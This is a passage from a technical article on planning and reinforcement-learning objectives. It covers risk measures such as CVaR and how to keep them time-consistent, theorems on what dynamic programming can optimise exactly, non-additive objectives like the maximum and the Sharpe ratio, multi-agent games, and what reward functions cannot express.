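| Take the certain 10 | 10 (50%), 40 (50%) | 10 | 10 |
| Gamble | 0 (25%), 30 (25%), 40 (50%) | **30** | **15** |

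Before the first toss, planning to gamble after tails is better under both criteria. But after tails, an agent that reapplies either criterion values the gamble at 0 and takes the certain 10. An agent using backward induction makes the same mistake, because it chooses what to do after tails without considering what could have happened on heads.

For CVaR, the remedy starts from the formula

CVaR = max over b of { b − E[max(0, b − v)] / α },

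where α is the share of outcomes in the worst part. For a fixed b, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below b. This is an ordinary expected cost, paid at the end, if the state includes the running total. In the example with the extra toss, the best b is 30. After tails, the certain 10 falls short by 20 and the gamble by 15 on average, so the agent keeps to its plan and gambles.

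Marthe and colleagues credit Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott with using a running total in this way in 2011, and note that the resulting algorithms need much more computation. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops a general method of this kind, which pairs each state with a running quantity called a "stock" and works with the whole distribution of future reward.

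### What dynamic programming can optimise exactly

Marthe and colleagues ask which criteria a planner can optimise by working backwards without storing past rewards. They consider finite horizons and undiscounted sums, and they let the planner keep the entire distribution of future reward in each state. Even so, a criterion must have two properties to give the right answer in every MDP:

- Independence, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms: mixing in a third distribution doesn't reverse a ranking.
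- Translation: adding the same constant to every outcome of both distributions doesn't reverse the ranking.

Percentiles and CVaR violate independence, as the extra coin toss showed. The target of 20 violates translation, because an agent with nothing can reach it only by gambling, but an agent that already has 10 is sure to reach it by taking the certain 10.

Their main theorem is that the only continuous criteria with both properties are the expectation and the exponential criterion, apart from criteria that rank distributions the same way as one of these. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, continuity and independence imply that the agent maximises the expectation of some utility u. The translation property then requires that adding a constant c to every outcome leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged, so u(x + c) = A(c) · u(x) + B(c) for some A(c) > 0. The only continuous increasing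 solutions are linear or exponential.

The theorem doesn't apply to the worst-case criterion because that criterion isn't continuous. A one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster can change its value completely. For other criteria, the theorem implies that planners need a larger state or another method, not that optimisation is impossible. This is a good reason for planners to prefer expected costs, but it doesn't answer Koenig and colleagues' complaint that many applications need a different criterion.

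Evaluating a given policy is easier than finding the best one. A planner can compute the variance of the total exactly by keeping the expected total and the expected squared total for each state. Computing percentiles or CVaR generally requires approximating the whole distribution. Marthe and colleagues tested such an approximation on a 70-step chain with rewards of 0 or 1, storing 1,000 values per distribution. Their theoretical bound on the average error in the stored percentiles was 2.45, and the actual error was about half that.

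When the running total matters, planners can sometimes store it compactly. Koenig and colleagues describe methods that give each state a function of wealth, meaning the running total, instead of a single value. If the function consists of a few straight-line pieces, the planner can update the whole function at once. These methods suit a lunar rover with a fixed energy budget, because a plan that saves energy on average may still be too likely to exceed the budget.

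### Summaries that are not sums

An objective can also combine the rewards within a single sequence in ways other than adding them. It may use the minimum, as when a network's speed depends on its slowest link, or the maximum, as when a search for a new molecule is judged by the best one found. Investors use the Sharpe ratio, the mean return divided by its standard deviation, to favour steady gains.

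Using these summaries doesn't necessarily make an agent cautious about which sequence will occur. If a single coin toss decides whether the agent earns 0 at every step or 30 at every step, the rewards have no variance within either sequence. A penalty on that variance is therefore zero however the coin lands.

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) converts objectives such as the maximum reward or the Sharpe ratio into ordinary sums. At each step, the agent receives the amount by which the latest reward changes the objective's value. For a maximum, rewards of 3, 1, 5 and 2 become 3, 0, 2 and 0, which add up to 5. The state must include enough of the past to compute these changes, which is only the highest reward so far for a maximum, and the mean, the mean square and the number of steps for the Sharpe ratio.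 The conversion is exact even when outcomes are random.

A two-step example shows why the memory matters. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a risky action that earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. It maximizes the expected minimum of the two rewards. If the first reward is 1, the risky action is better, with an expected minimum of 0.7 against 0. If the first reward is −1, the certain 0 is better, because the minimum is already −1 and the risky action can only lower it.

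An agent that remembers the first reward gets −0.15 on average. The best policy without memory always takes the risky action and gets −0.2. Nägele and colleagues report −0.5 for an earlier method and attribute this to its lack of memory, but most of the gap has a different cause. The published values imply that the earlier method assigned 0 to the end of the sequence. This caps every minimum at 0, so earning 1 counts no more than earning 0. Assigning infinity to the end would have given −0.2.

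They applied the conversion to several learning tasks:

- A simulated lunar lander with a penalty on its maximum speed found better trade-offs between speed and its other goals than one with a penalty on squared speed at every step.
- In a task that simplifies diagrams of quantum processes, learners that counted the best diagram found, rather than the last, needed about half as many training steps to reach the best performance.
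- In a search for programs that prepare quantum states, counting the best result improved average performance over training by 3% to 62%. It made almost no difference in a search for error-correcting codes.
- In a portfolio task with 11 stock-market sectors, training on the exact Sharpe ratio raised it from 10.5 to 13.3 on the training years, compared with a standard approximation. On the test years, the two scored 0.51 and 0.53.

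The portfolio result shows that the conversion can optimise the stated objective without improving the outcomes an investor cares about. Nägele and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, leave the state unchanged and predict a few statistics of future rewards. For an average, the learner predicts the number of remaining rewards and their sum, updates both as it works backwards, and divides at the end. This evaluates a given policy exactly in a deterministic environment, but finding the best policy is harder. Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is best from every state, and such a policy may not exist. Suppose an agent earns 0 and then chooses between one reward of 10 and six rewards of 9. When it makes the choice, the single 10 has the higher average. From the start, the averages are 5 and 7.7,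 so the six 9s are better, and no policy is best from both states. The paper leaves a full treatment of stochastic environments to future work.

On the same portfolio task, they report an average test Sharpe ratio of 1.12 for their method and 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' method. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because there were only five runs and the standard deviations were 0.92 and 0.79. Their lunar lander experiment is more instructive. When they subtracted the variance of the rewards from the discounted sum, the lander learned to hover until the mission ended, because landing brings an unusually large reward and crashing an unusually large penalty, and either would raise the variance.

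### Other agents

Suppose a courier can take the left road with a parcel worth 10 or the right road with one worth 30. A thief guards one road and takes the parcel if the courier uses that road. If the thief sees the courier's choice before choosing, the courier gets 0 either way. If the courier sees the thief's choice before choosing, the thief guards the right road and the courier gets 10. When one player sees the other's choice before moving, a planner can alternate between a maximum and a minimum, and neither player needs to choose at random.

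Suppose a courier earns 10 on the left road and 30 on the right, but nothing if a thief is guarding the road taken. If they choose at the same time, a deterministic policy guarantees the courier only 0, because the thief may predict the choice and guard that road. A courier who takes the left road with probability p earns 30(1 − p) on average if the thief guards the left and 10p if the thief guards the right. The lower of these averages is highest at p = 0.75, where both equal 7.5. To maximize the worst-case average, the courier should therefore take the less valuable road three-quarters of the time.

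Lloyd Shapley extended this idea to sequences of decisions in 1953. In each state, the players face a table of payoffs. Each entry is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The state's value is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee by randomizing over actions. Repeatedly updating the values this way converges for γ below 1, as it does for a single agent.

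In the cooperative case, a planner that controls every agent can treat a combination of their actions as one action and solve an ordinary MDP. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that this approach doesn't work for agents who choose independently. Suppose two couriers can each take one of two roads, and they earn 30 if they take the same road and nothing otherwise. The planner does equally well by sending both down either road. But if each courier picks a road by tossing a coin, they match half the time and earn 15 on average. An agent can treat the others as part of its environment while their policies stay fixed, but not while they are all learning.

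When agents have separate goals that only partly conflict, there may be several equilibria, in which no agent can gain by being the only one to change its policy. Koenig and colleagues note that such games generally have no unique solution, so the objective functions don't determine a single best policy.

### What rewards cannot express

Even a single agent with no dislike of risk can have a goal that no reward function expresses. David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that this is true of some sets of acceptable policies and some rankings of policies or sequences. Suppose an agent visits two rooms and must turn the same way in both, either left or right. If a reward function makes both "always left" and "always right" optimal, then both turns are optimal in each room. Turning left in one room and right in the other is therefore also optimal, although it breaks the rule.

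*Generalizing Objective-Specification in Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, 2024) lists imitation, pure exploration and limits on a second cost among the objectives that rewards cannot easily express. Santos studies objectives that depend on how often a policy visits each state or takes each action. An expected sum multiplies each frequency by a fixed reward, so it can't reward balance itself. If an agent should take each of two actions half the time, any reward function that makes this optimal must make the two actions equally good, so always taking the first is also optimal.

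In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate extended such results to objectives that combine several rewards, are sensitive to risk, or depend on what the agent could do. An objective of the last kind might require a robot to keep a route back to its charger open, even if it never uses the route. Skalse and Abate found that one reward function based on the current state and action can't express most objectives of these kinds. In 2024, Rohan Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways to specify an objective and found none that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

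Enlarging the state answers many of these objections, as it did for the tourist with two museums. In the two-room example, the state only needs to include the direction of the first turn. Koenig and colleagues describe a general method for rules about whole sequences, such as serving every customer within five steps of a request. The planner builds a small machine that tracks whether the agent is following the rule and adds the machine's current condition to the state.

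Memory helps only when the goal concerns what happens within one run. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose one of two actions, then repeats that action until the run ends. Averaged over many runs, it takes each action half the time, but no single run is balanced. If every run should be balanced, the state can include a count of each action, and the agent can earn a reward at the end for equal counts. But memory doesn't help if the goal is for runs to differ from one another, because a record of one run can't show whether it differs from the others.
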